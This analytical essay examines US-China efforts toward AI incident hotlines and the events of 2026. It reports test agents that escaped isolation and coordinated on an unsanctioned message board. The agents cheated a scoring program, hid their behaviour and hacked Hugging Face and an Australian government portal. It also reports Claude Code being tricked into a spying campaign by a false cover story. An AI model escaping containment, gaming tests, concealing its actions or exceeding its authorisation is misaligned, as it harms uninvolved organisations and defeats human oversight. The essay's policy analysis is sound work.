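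The workshop's participants couldn't say what would bring governments in, though they did not say that a crisis had to come first. They also left cyber risks out of their discussion, arguing that the subject already had its own legal debates and deserved its own forum. This looks unfortunate in hindsight, since the most alarming AI events of the next three years were break-ins to computer networks.

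In June 2024, Ruhl proposed a hotline for AI incidents that combines the 1963 link with the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. In one emergency he imagined, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US government wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a company in a third country is gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together. Ruhl also wanted them to announce large AI training runs, much as the 1971 agreement requires notice of some missile launches.

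Ruhl wanted governments to act before a crisis, and thought they could agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. He argued that China's military sometimes responds to such calls, citing reports that an American general used the defence hotline in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

None of these authors thought a crisis was necessary, but their views aren't independent of one another. Ruhl discloses that he managed the fund that paid for the second CNAS study, and CNAS staff took part in the OpenAI workshop. People who write proposals also tend to believe that a good proposal can succeed on its merits.

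### What governments did without an AI crisis

In February 2023, a month before the Black Sea collision, the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, counts it as an existing confidence-building measure and says that sixty countries have endorsed it. China and Russia were not among them. The declaration shows that governments will adopt principles for military AI without a scare first, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals will do so.

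The talks Biden and Xi had promised in California took place in Geneva in May 2024, but the two governments announced no measure afterwards. Chris McGuire, who led work on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, later said that the Chinese side "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks". According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), the American experts wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. This is an American account, and Chinese officials might say the chip controls were the real obstacle to trust.

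Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. CNAS had suggested a similar commitment in 2021. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, Kahn (2022) had urged the five main nuclear powers to make a joint declaration. Contrary to the crisis claim, she thought the best time to agree was before anyone had put machine learning into nuclear command systems, because human control was already standard practice and nobody would have to give anything up by promising to keep it.

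The statement is consistent with her argument, though only two of the five powers made it. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 doesn't support the strong form of the crisis claim, even though Kahn and others who write about AI and nuclear weapons keep returning to it. It happened in a third country, 41 years before Washington and Beijing acted in 2024, so it can't explain why they acted then. A more recent influence was the breakdown in communication after the balloon incident of 2023. Biden stressed the danger of miscommunication when he met Xi that November. However, the balloon had nothing to do with AI, and the dispute was more about a deliberate intrusion than a nuclear accident.

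### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to run a hacking campaign. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September. The attackers got the agent to help by presenting the work as defensive tests for a security firm. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

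Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and Beijing rejected the accusation. Some security researchers doubted that the agent had worked so independently, partly because Anthropic published few technical details. Anthropic also reported that the agent made things up, such as login details that didn't work.

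Even on a sceptical reading, this was alarming. A rival power had apparently used a commercial AI agent against American targets, and the agent's maker had said so publicly. Yet over the following six months, the United States and China did not agree on a hotline, notifications or rules of conduct for AI.

This counts against the idea that any sufficiently alarming AI event will produce a confidence-building measure. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a crisis speeds adoption, because nobody suggested that this campaign was an accident, and a government that has ordered a break-in doesn't want a hotline for explaining it.

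The campaign did, however, give American companies that find an unknown AI agent in their networks good reason to suspect the Chinese government, even if the agent has escaped from somebody's control. That risk of misunderstanding strengthened the case for a direct line between the two governments, but the campaign also gave Washington less reason to believe what Beijing might say on it.

### Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026

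Trump told reporters on 15 May 2026, on the flight home from Beijing, that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which guardrails, he said only that he meant the ones "that we talk about all the time", as Tech Times reports. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was a little more definite, saying that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to Space War.

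On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the Chinese and US presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but the published accounts of his remarks don't mention accidents, incidents or a hotline.

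Trump's account of what Xi told him was mostly about the AI race. Guldogan (2026), in *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*, quotes Trump as saying that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" and saw the two countries as far ahead of all others. This is Trump's version of a private conversation, so it is better evidence of Trump's view than of Xi's.

Fudan University cites a Reuters report that, before the visit, Trump's diplomatic team thought the two countries needed channels to avoid accidental conflict. The team hoped to use the meeting to set up a formal way to communicate about AI. A White House official was more cautious, saying it was "yet to be determined" how formal any channel would be.

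These remarks bear directly on the incident channel that the two presidents agreed to set up in September, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The serious AI incidents of 2026 became public only in July, so they can't have given American officials the idea of a channel, which some officials already wanted in May. They can't have caused the earlier agreement to open a dialogue either. At most, the incidents helped turn a loose agreement to talk into an agreement on a specific channel. The position in May resembles that of July 1962, when both governments' proposals already included a direct link, except that in 2026 the two leaders had also agreed to discuss the subject.

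However, an assessment that Anthropic had published in early April may have helped. It covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and could combine them into working attacks without an expert's help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected Chinese models to catch up within six to twelve months.

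Tech Times calls Mythos the immediate reason that AI safety reached the summit's agenda. The timing fits, and White House officials raised models like Mythos with reporters. But Mythos can't be the whole explanation, since the two governments had already held AI talks in 2024 without it. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes the May agreement as "resuming" that dialogue.

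Whether Mythos counts as a crisis depends on the definition. The company that built it published a demonstration of its dangerous ability, and the announcement itself harmed nobody. It would count as a warning shot in the broad sense, but not as a near-miss or a focusing event. If it did prompt the talks, a frightening demonstration can have some of the effects that people expect of a crisis.

### Why governments were slow

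By the spring of 2026, governments had produced only a declaration that China had not joined, one inconclusive meeting and a promise about nuclear weapons that required neither side to give anything up. One explanation is that no crisis had pushed them to do more. At least three others are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No AI crisis had happened | Few measures before a serious scare, then quick agreement on one that fits the danger |
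| Strategic competition | Agreement when relations allow it and neither side loses an advantage; alarms alone change little |
| Private developers hold the information | Early agreement on weapons that governments control themselves, and delay on commercial AI models |
| No agreed definition of an AI incident | General principles and dialogue, but no duty to notify the other side of incidents |

Competition explains much of the record, including why the Geneva talks turned to chips and why the two presidents could agree on the one promise that required neither to give anything up. It also explains why the spying campaign led to an accusation rather than negotiations.

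The May 2026 summit is harder to fit into this comparison, because the two governments agreed to talk despite their disputes over technology. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that around that time the White House was accusing Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a company with a Chinese-founded AI agent.

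Bessent said Washington could talk "because we are in the lead". If he meant it, competition doesn't always prevent talks, since a government may feel safer discussing limits from a position of strength. It is less clear why the government that is behind would agree. Just before the summit, McGuire argued that Beijing mainly wants access to chips and won't negotiate on safety in good faith, and an agreement to hold a dialogue is consistent with that view.

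The declaration of 2023 and the statement of 2024 were both about military AI, even though rivals might be expected to find that subject the hardest because they guard military secrets most closely. The role of private companies can explain this, where competition cannot, if governments can speak with confidence only about the systems they run themselves. Shoker and colleagues write that officials will struggle to reassure a rival about abilities that they don't know exist in their own country. Washington's knowledge of both the spying campaign and Mythos depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to report.

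Ruhl's plan to announce large training runs had the same weakness. It relied on a 2023 executive order that required American companies to tell their government about such runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But private control of information can't explain the lack of a hotline. Two governments can install one without any company's help, although what they later say on it is a separate problem.

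The participants in the 2023 workshop couldn't agree on which kinds of model behaviour or misuse should count as an incident. They distinguished a model developing a dangerous new ability from people misusing a model on a large scale. The 2025 spying campaign is an example of the second. An American official might well call it an AI incident, while a Chinese official would presumably deny that there was anything to report. CNAS notes that disagreement over basic terms has also held back rules for cyberspace, though it adds that some countries simply wanted to avoid limits on their own actions there.

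Even so, vague terms have not stopped governments that wanted an agreement. The naval rules of 1972 set no minimum distance, and the 1971 agreement covered any "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The lack of a definition probably delays a duty to notify more than a hotline, and it may partly result from the governments' lack of interest.

The lack of a crisis is the hardest of these explanations to judge from the years before 2026, because they all predict slow progress. A better test is what happens after a serious AI accident. We would expect the two governments to agree quickly if the lack of a crisis was holding them back, but to blame each other and agree on nothing if competition was the obstacle, as they did after the 2001 collision off Hainan. The May 2026 talks weaken this test somewhat, because they showed that relations already allowed some cooperation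 before any accident was public. A quick agreement later in the year would therefore fit both explanations.

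## The AI incidents of 2026 and how far they amounted to a crisis

In a serious accident over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to attack it. Two months later CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. The attack on Hugging Face drew worldwide attention but involved no rival state. The ship episode, if CNN's account is right, brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation but had little political effect.

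### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got around the isolation on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems, and by 11 July they were breaking into its systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

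Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents had behaved this way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board, which OpenAI had not sanctioned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers write that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

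About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. AFP's story on the investigation reported that nearly 700 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) mentions thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages, but the investigators' count is the safer figure for that week.

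The harm was real but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Many other developers build on those files, so tampering could have spread to their products.

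Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it told the public that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a day after an alert about odd activity in its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and said that its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July, nine days after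 the attack began and a week after it ended.

This delay makes the case very different from the stray missile that the CIA's analysts considered in 1961. They assumed that a leader would know he had lost control of it. OpenAI didn't know it had lost control until 20 July, so even a good communications line would not have let it warn anybody before then.

Once the two companies compared evidence, they settled the question within a day. It helped that neither suspected the other. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Two hostile governments would find this much harder, since each would have to share its investigators' findings and believe the other's reply.

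A model's nationality also didn't show who was behind the attack or the defence. Hugging Face, an American company, was investigating an attack by American models. When its staff asked commercial AI models for help, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, a freely available model from the Beijing company Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

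OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The company's own chronology gives the details:

- On 12 May an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own.
- By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time.
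- On 27 June staff looked into a security alert, traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop.
- On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server, and took it offline.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests.

The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood what the message board meant. Staff seem to have treated each alarm as a separate fault to repair, so they kept working with the research model despite repeated alarms over two months. OpenAI stopped only after the attack on another company, and had halted all work with the model by 25 July.

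### Breaches in Australia and at other companies

OpenAI's agents had also got into a foreign government's system. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site, they tried to break into two American and two Australian sites in May and June, and got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the data they took was not confidential. Babel's details on Australia need some caution, because its account of the Hugging Face attack wrongly describes Hugging Face as the place where OpenAI ran its tests. But the New York Times also reported the breach on 23 September, in an article that Biddle cites.

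The Medicare breach did little harm, but of the 2026 cases it most resembles what the convention on nuclear accidents covers, because something went wrong in one country and affected another, whose government needed to know. The Soviet authorities took nearly three days to disclose Chernobyl, while the Medicare breach became public about three months after it happened. Australia is a close American ally, so there was no danger of a military response. The Chinese government would probably have been far more suspicious if its own portal had been breached and the explanation had come three months later.

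Agents from OpenAI also targeted the websites of the American education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Babel adds that researchers found the agents using at least ten outside websites to communicate with one another. In the spring the agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it to exchange tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour.

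Other companies had similar trouble. According to a columnist in DT Next, Anthropic reviewed its records after the attack on Hugging Face and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first break-in to April, so at least one had apparently gone unrecognised for about three months. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Babel reports that Google and Meta also said their models had got out of control during tests, but it gives no details.

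These disclosures make it hard to treat the attack on Hugging Face as a freak event at one careless company. The AI breaches look more like the incidents at sea of the 1960s, which shared a cause and mostly did minor damage. Those incidents, though, were between two rival navies whose officers saw each one happen. Nearly all the known AI breaches hit private organisations or American and allied agencies, and the companies responsible often found out late.

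By October the alarming news was mostly about deliberate misuse of AI. The newsletter Big Technology reported that security staff were calling the month "Black October" because AI was finding flaws faster than they could fix them. A 26-year-old had allegedly broken into several South Korean banks with Claude Code and a Chinese open-source tool. A group had attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America using models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

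None of these attacks brought down a major institution. They were crimes, so measures to prevent accidental war would not directly address them. But they make accidents harder to interpret, because a government that finds an unknown AI agent in its networks now has to consider whether it came from criminals, spies or someone's failed test.

### The reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship

The story that American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship comes from a single CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which was published on 18 September and relied on unnamed sources. Media in several countries repeated the story, but they took the facts from CNN, so their reports don't make it more likely to be true.

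The Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives one of the fuller accounts. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst in the US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, giving it secret intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's cargo list. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

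Commanders treated the report like any other and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it, and called off the operation.

The most dramatic details may come from only two of CNN's four sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that all four said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described armed troops getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes those details to all four. The retellings also differ on whether the same person called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

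The Pentagon and the special operations command in Hawaii, where the underlying intelligence came from, did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to the agency story in NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. About a week later, TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* still included no official comment. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

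The account is credible, since four people described the operation and the mistake is familiar. But without a document, the ship's name or official confirmation, it is not an established event. Official silence doesn't settle the matter, because the Pentagon would have reasons to avoid the subject whether the story was accurate or exaggerated.

Even if the story is entirely accurate, "almost started a war" is probably too strong. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. The Chinese government was furious, but there was no fighting. Troops boarding by force in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, especially if someone on the ship had resisted. Still, a bitter diplomatic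 dispute was more likely than a war.

The mistake may be less unusual than its consequences, since one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a plan to give AI tools to the department's three million staff, and CNN's sources described no common standard for checking the output. The Decoder reports a related failure, in which the American military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the military's early work on AI, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

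### Why the ship report had so little effect

Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026) describes alarm and outrage on social media the day the story broke. Yet ten days later Biddle complained that nobody seemed to care, and in October Big Technology called the report "widely-ignored". There was no visible follow-up by governments.

Biddle argues that politicians and journalists missed a danger that had already arisen under human supervision because they were preoccupied with vague predictions about machines with bad intentions. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and for weeks politicians and journalists had discussed little else about AI. CNN drew a similar contrast between AI escaping control and people acting on its false output.

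This is persuasive but incomplete. In the Hugging Face story, agents escaped and conspired, and Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superhuman AI, could call it "GPT's first felony". In the ship story, an analyst didn't check a source. Intelligence officers were making that mistake long before chatbots existed, so readers could easily see it as human error.

But the story also had practical disadvantages unrelated to science fiction. The danger had passed months earlier, and nobody had been hurt. Reporters had no ship to photograph and no named official to question. OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed its own accident within days and published a long report on it, which gave journalists and legislators plenty of material. Members of Congress unveiled a bill for an emergency AI "kill switch" two days after OpenAI's first announcement.

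Neither government had much reason to prolong the ship story, since their presidents were about to meet. An American investigation would also have embarrassed the Pentagon. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Communist Party-controlled Global Times, was strikingly mild and did not demand an apology. It quoted Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, who said that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models.

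The episode may have had influence despite the lack of public attention. The officials who called off the boarding knew about it in the spring, and some of them may have told others who were preparing for talks with China, though there is no public evidence that they did.

### Compared with October 1962

Five features made the Cuban missile crisis hard for governments to ignore. The three AI cases of 2026 that come closest to it each had only some of these features.

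| Feature | October 1962 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Reported near-boarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or damage | A Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba | No deaths; theft of private code and login details | No deaths; loss of data that Albanese called non-confidential | None |
| Two rival states | Yes | No, two American companies | No, an American company and an allied government | Yes, but with no sign that China knew |
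| Leaders personally engaged | Kennedy and Khrushchev, throughout | None during the attack | The Australian prime minister, afterwards | None reported |
| Deadline | A few days, before a likely American attack | None | None | Probably hours, for the American side only |
| Public knowledge | During the crisis, from 22 October | From 16 July, three days after the attack ended | In September, about three months late | In September, months late |

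The near-boarding comes closest to a crisis because it involved a rival state and a deadline, the features that matter most for a hotline. But a crisis between two governments requires both to know they are in one. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to guess what the other would do next and wait for letters. In the spring of 2026, as far as anyone has reported, only American officers knew of the danger, and they removed it by checking their own intelligence, so the president did not have to try to reach Beijing.

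The ship episode is more like one of the hidden near-misses within the missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and accounts emerged only decades later that its captain had considered firing it. The submarine arguably came closer to causing a nuclear war than anything the public saw that week, but it can't have persuaded Kennedy to want a hotline, because he never heard of the near-miss.

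The attack on Hugging Face falls much further short of the 1962 crisis, because no armed forces were involved and nobody had to make a quick decision about war. It was clearly a warning shot, though. Before July, few people outside the AI companies had reason to think that hundreds of agents might cooperate against a company that had nothing to do with their task, or that their developer might not notice for more than a week. Axios also called it a warning shot, and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major one and "might be the last one we get".

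The attack also became a focusing event, although the harm was small. The columnist in DT Next had thought it premature, or even scaremongering, to write about AI as a threat to human survival, but changed course because of that summer's incidents. According to Babel, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to join an international effort to limit the autonomous development of AI. A Politico poll found 47.7 per cent of Americans in favour of pausing development of more advanced models and 30.6 per cent against. In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke at the UN Security Council.

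It is unclear how much of this the attack itself caused. Coxon's resignation and the later disclosures added greatly to the alarm in September, and Babel describes Coxon as the largest single cause. But his warning might have reached fewer people if the public had not already read about agents escaping from a test.

A large part of the public was alarmed about AI in 2026, but President Trump dismissed the threat. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an event in Los Angeles and told him over a loudspeaker that the threat from AI was a hoax. This was nearly the reverse of October 1962, when Kennedy had no doubt that the missiles were real. Trump's attitude makes it harder to explain the incident channel, which American officials announced less than two weeks later, as the act of a frightened leader.

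### The argument over the Cuban parallel

In September 2026, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News explicitly compared the Cuban missile crisis with the AI race between the United States and China, rather than with one of the year's accidents. A race has no deadline and no single day on which two leaders must decide, so it is more like the years of nuclear competition before the missile crisis. Her comparison works as a warning that a crisis may come, but it doesn't show that one had happened by September.

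Biddle goes further about the ship, writing that the episode "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". For that to happen, the troops would have had to board, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to let the fighting grow into a general nuclear war. Each step is possible, but the Yinhe dispute suggests that events could easily have stopped at the first. He argues more convincingly that the ship deserved at least as much attention as the break-ins, because it directly involved the armed forces of a nuclear power.

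Other writers implicitly reject the parallel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy still treated the first AI crisis as a future event to prepare for after the attack on Hugging Face and the CNN report had become public. Big Technology wrote of "the lack of a catastrophe happening yet" and expected that the world would need to experience one before it recognised the risks.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is the most dismissive about the near-boarding. It accepts that such a mistake could have started a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances, and that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. But because officials caught the error in time, it concludes that the episode "was merely a misuse of resources". This judges the danger entirely by the outcome. By that standard, the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught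 in 1983 wouldn't count as a near-miss either.

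## The US–China AI incident channel and the Shenzhen summit, September to December 2026

On 20 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, American officials proposed an AI incident channel to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events.

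Bessent presented the channel as a line of communication, not anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, an issue Beijing has long wanted to reopen. According to the American account, chips had sidetracked the 2024 Geneva talks, so leaving them out removed one known obstacle.

Relations over AI were bad at the time. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) lists the four companies the agencies named, including Z.ai, whose free model Hugging Face had used to investigate the July attack. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it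 to suppress Chinese companies.

Chinese officials did not respond publicly to the American proposal at first. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. President Trump's approval was also uncertain. Lawrence and Nitzberg cited sources who said the decision was Trump's (*Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, 2026).

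Seoul Shinmun's *미중 담판, AI ‘빅딜’ 관세 ‘노딜’ 촉각* (2026) relays more of the same Fox Business reporting. The line would resemble the nuclear hotline and was apparently meant to let the two governments respond immediately if an AI system got out of control, for example by hacking or creating a military threat. The newspaper doubted that Trump would accept it, because he had dismissed calls to slow AI development.

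### The American and Chinese texts

The summit in Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included the incident channel. Xinhua published the Chinese government's list of results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American wording.

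| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
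| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The two governments describe the channel in almost the same words, so they must have negotiated the wording. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake".

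The Chinese list includes no such agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The channel probably covers ordinary AI systems in both versions, because the White House applied the term "superintelligence" to "the applicable emerging technologies" and Trump uses it for AI in general. The term normally means a system far more capable than any human, so if officials took the name literally, the channel would not cover a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo.

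The following Monday, China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They had already held the first session during the trade talks of 20–23 September, before the presidents' announcement.

The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News counts this work among the summit's results. The memorandum is separate from the incident channel but might be more useful in a case like the reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship, when commanders would need to reach each other quickly.

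The White House stressed the limits of what it had accepted. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither the United States nor China had joined the 22 countries that called for worldwide oversight of AI earlier that week. A channel between the two governments suited both because it left each free to develop AI as it liked.

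### What the two governments left open

Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear what kinds of notification the two sides would give each other. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists in Washington what they expected and got different answers.

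Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

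These definitions would give different results for the events of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face fits Triolo's description and the first of Sisson's categories, but it probably did too little damage to meet Chan's standard. A low threshold like Triolo's could produce many messages, since AI companies reported several break-ins in a few months. Frequent messages might help, as regular traffic has helped the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but a rival would also learn something from each notice about a company's models and their weaknesses.

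The reported near-boarding fits none of the three definitions well. No agent broke into anything, nobody was hurt, and an analyst's unchecked use of a chatbot is neither a research accident nor an attack. It might qualify under Bessent's broader phrase, a national security event. Even so, reporting it would have required Washington to admit to Beijing that it had nearly seized a Chinese ship by mistake, and a notification channel does little to encourage that.

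It is also unclear who would answer. Triolo said the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Neither government has publicly named an office or promised that someone will be on duty at night. American calls to China have often gone unanswered, so who answers may matter more than how an incident is defined.

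Bessent and He are the only officials named, and they lead the dialogue but may not lead the channel. They meet often, which keeps the subject on the agenda, but a trade dispute could interrupt their contact. The annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement had some protection from such disputes because naval officers ran them. An AI channel that depends on trade officials would lack that protection, so Triolo's technical staff would be a safer choice.

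A government can't warn others about an AI incident until a company reports it. Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to pass a report on.

Neither the United States nor China has a complete system for reporting AI safety incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled.

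In the voluntary accord signed at the White House in late September, leading technology companies promised to find and fix safety problems. They did not commit to notifying a regulator or to reporting by any deadline. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways for companies to report breaches and cyberattacks. It has no regulatory powers, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

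The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides the work among many agencies. The Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded security tests and safeguards against loss of control. The industry and science ministries and the state planning commission also help with supervision. Lee and Hedlin note that China has no specialised central body for testing AI. The United States has one, but its budget is only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's.

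Even under a strict reporting law, OpenAI could not have reported the Hugging Face attack before tracing it to its own agents. Hugging Face, as the victim, knew about the attack much sooner. A system that also took reports from victims would warn governments earlier, though they might not yet know whose agent was responsible.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent gave his fullest account of the channel's purpose on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

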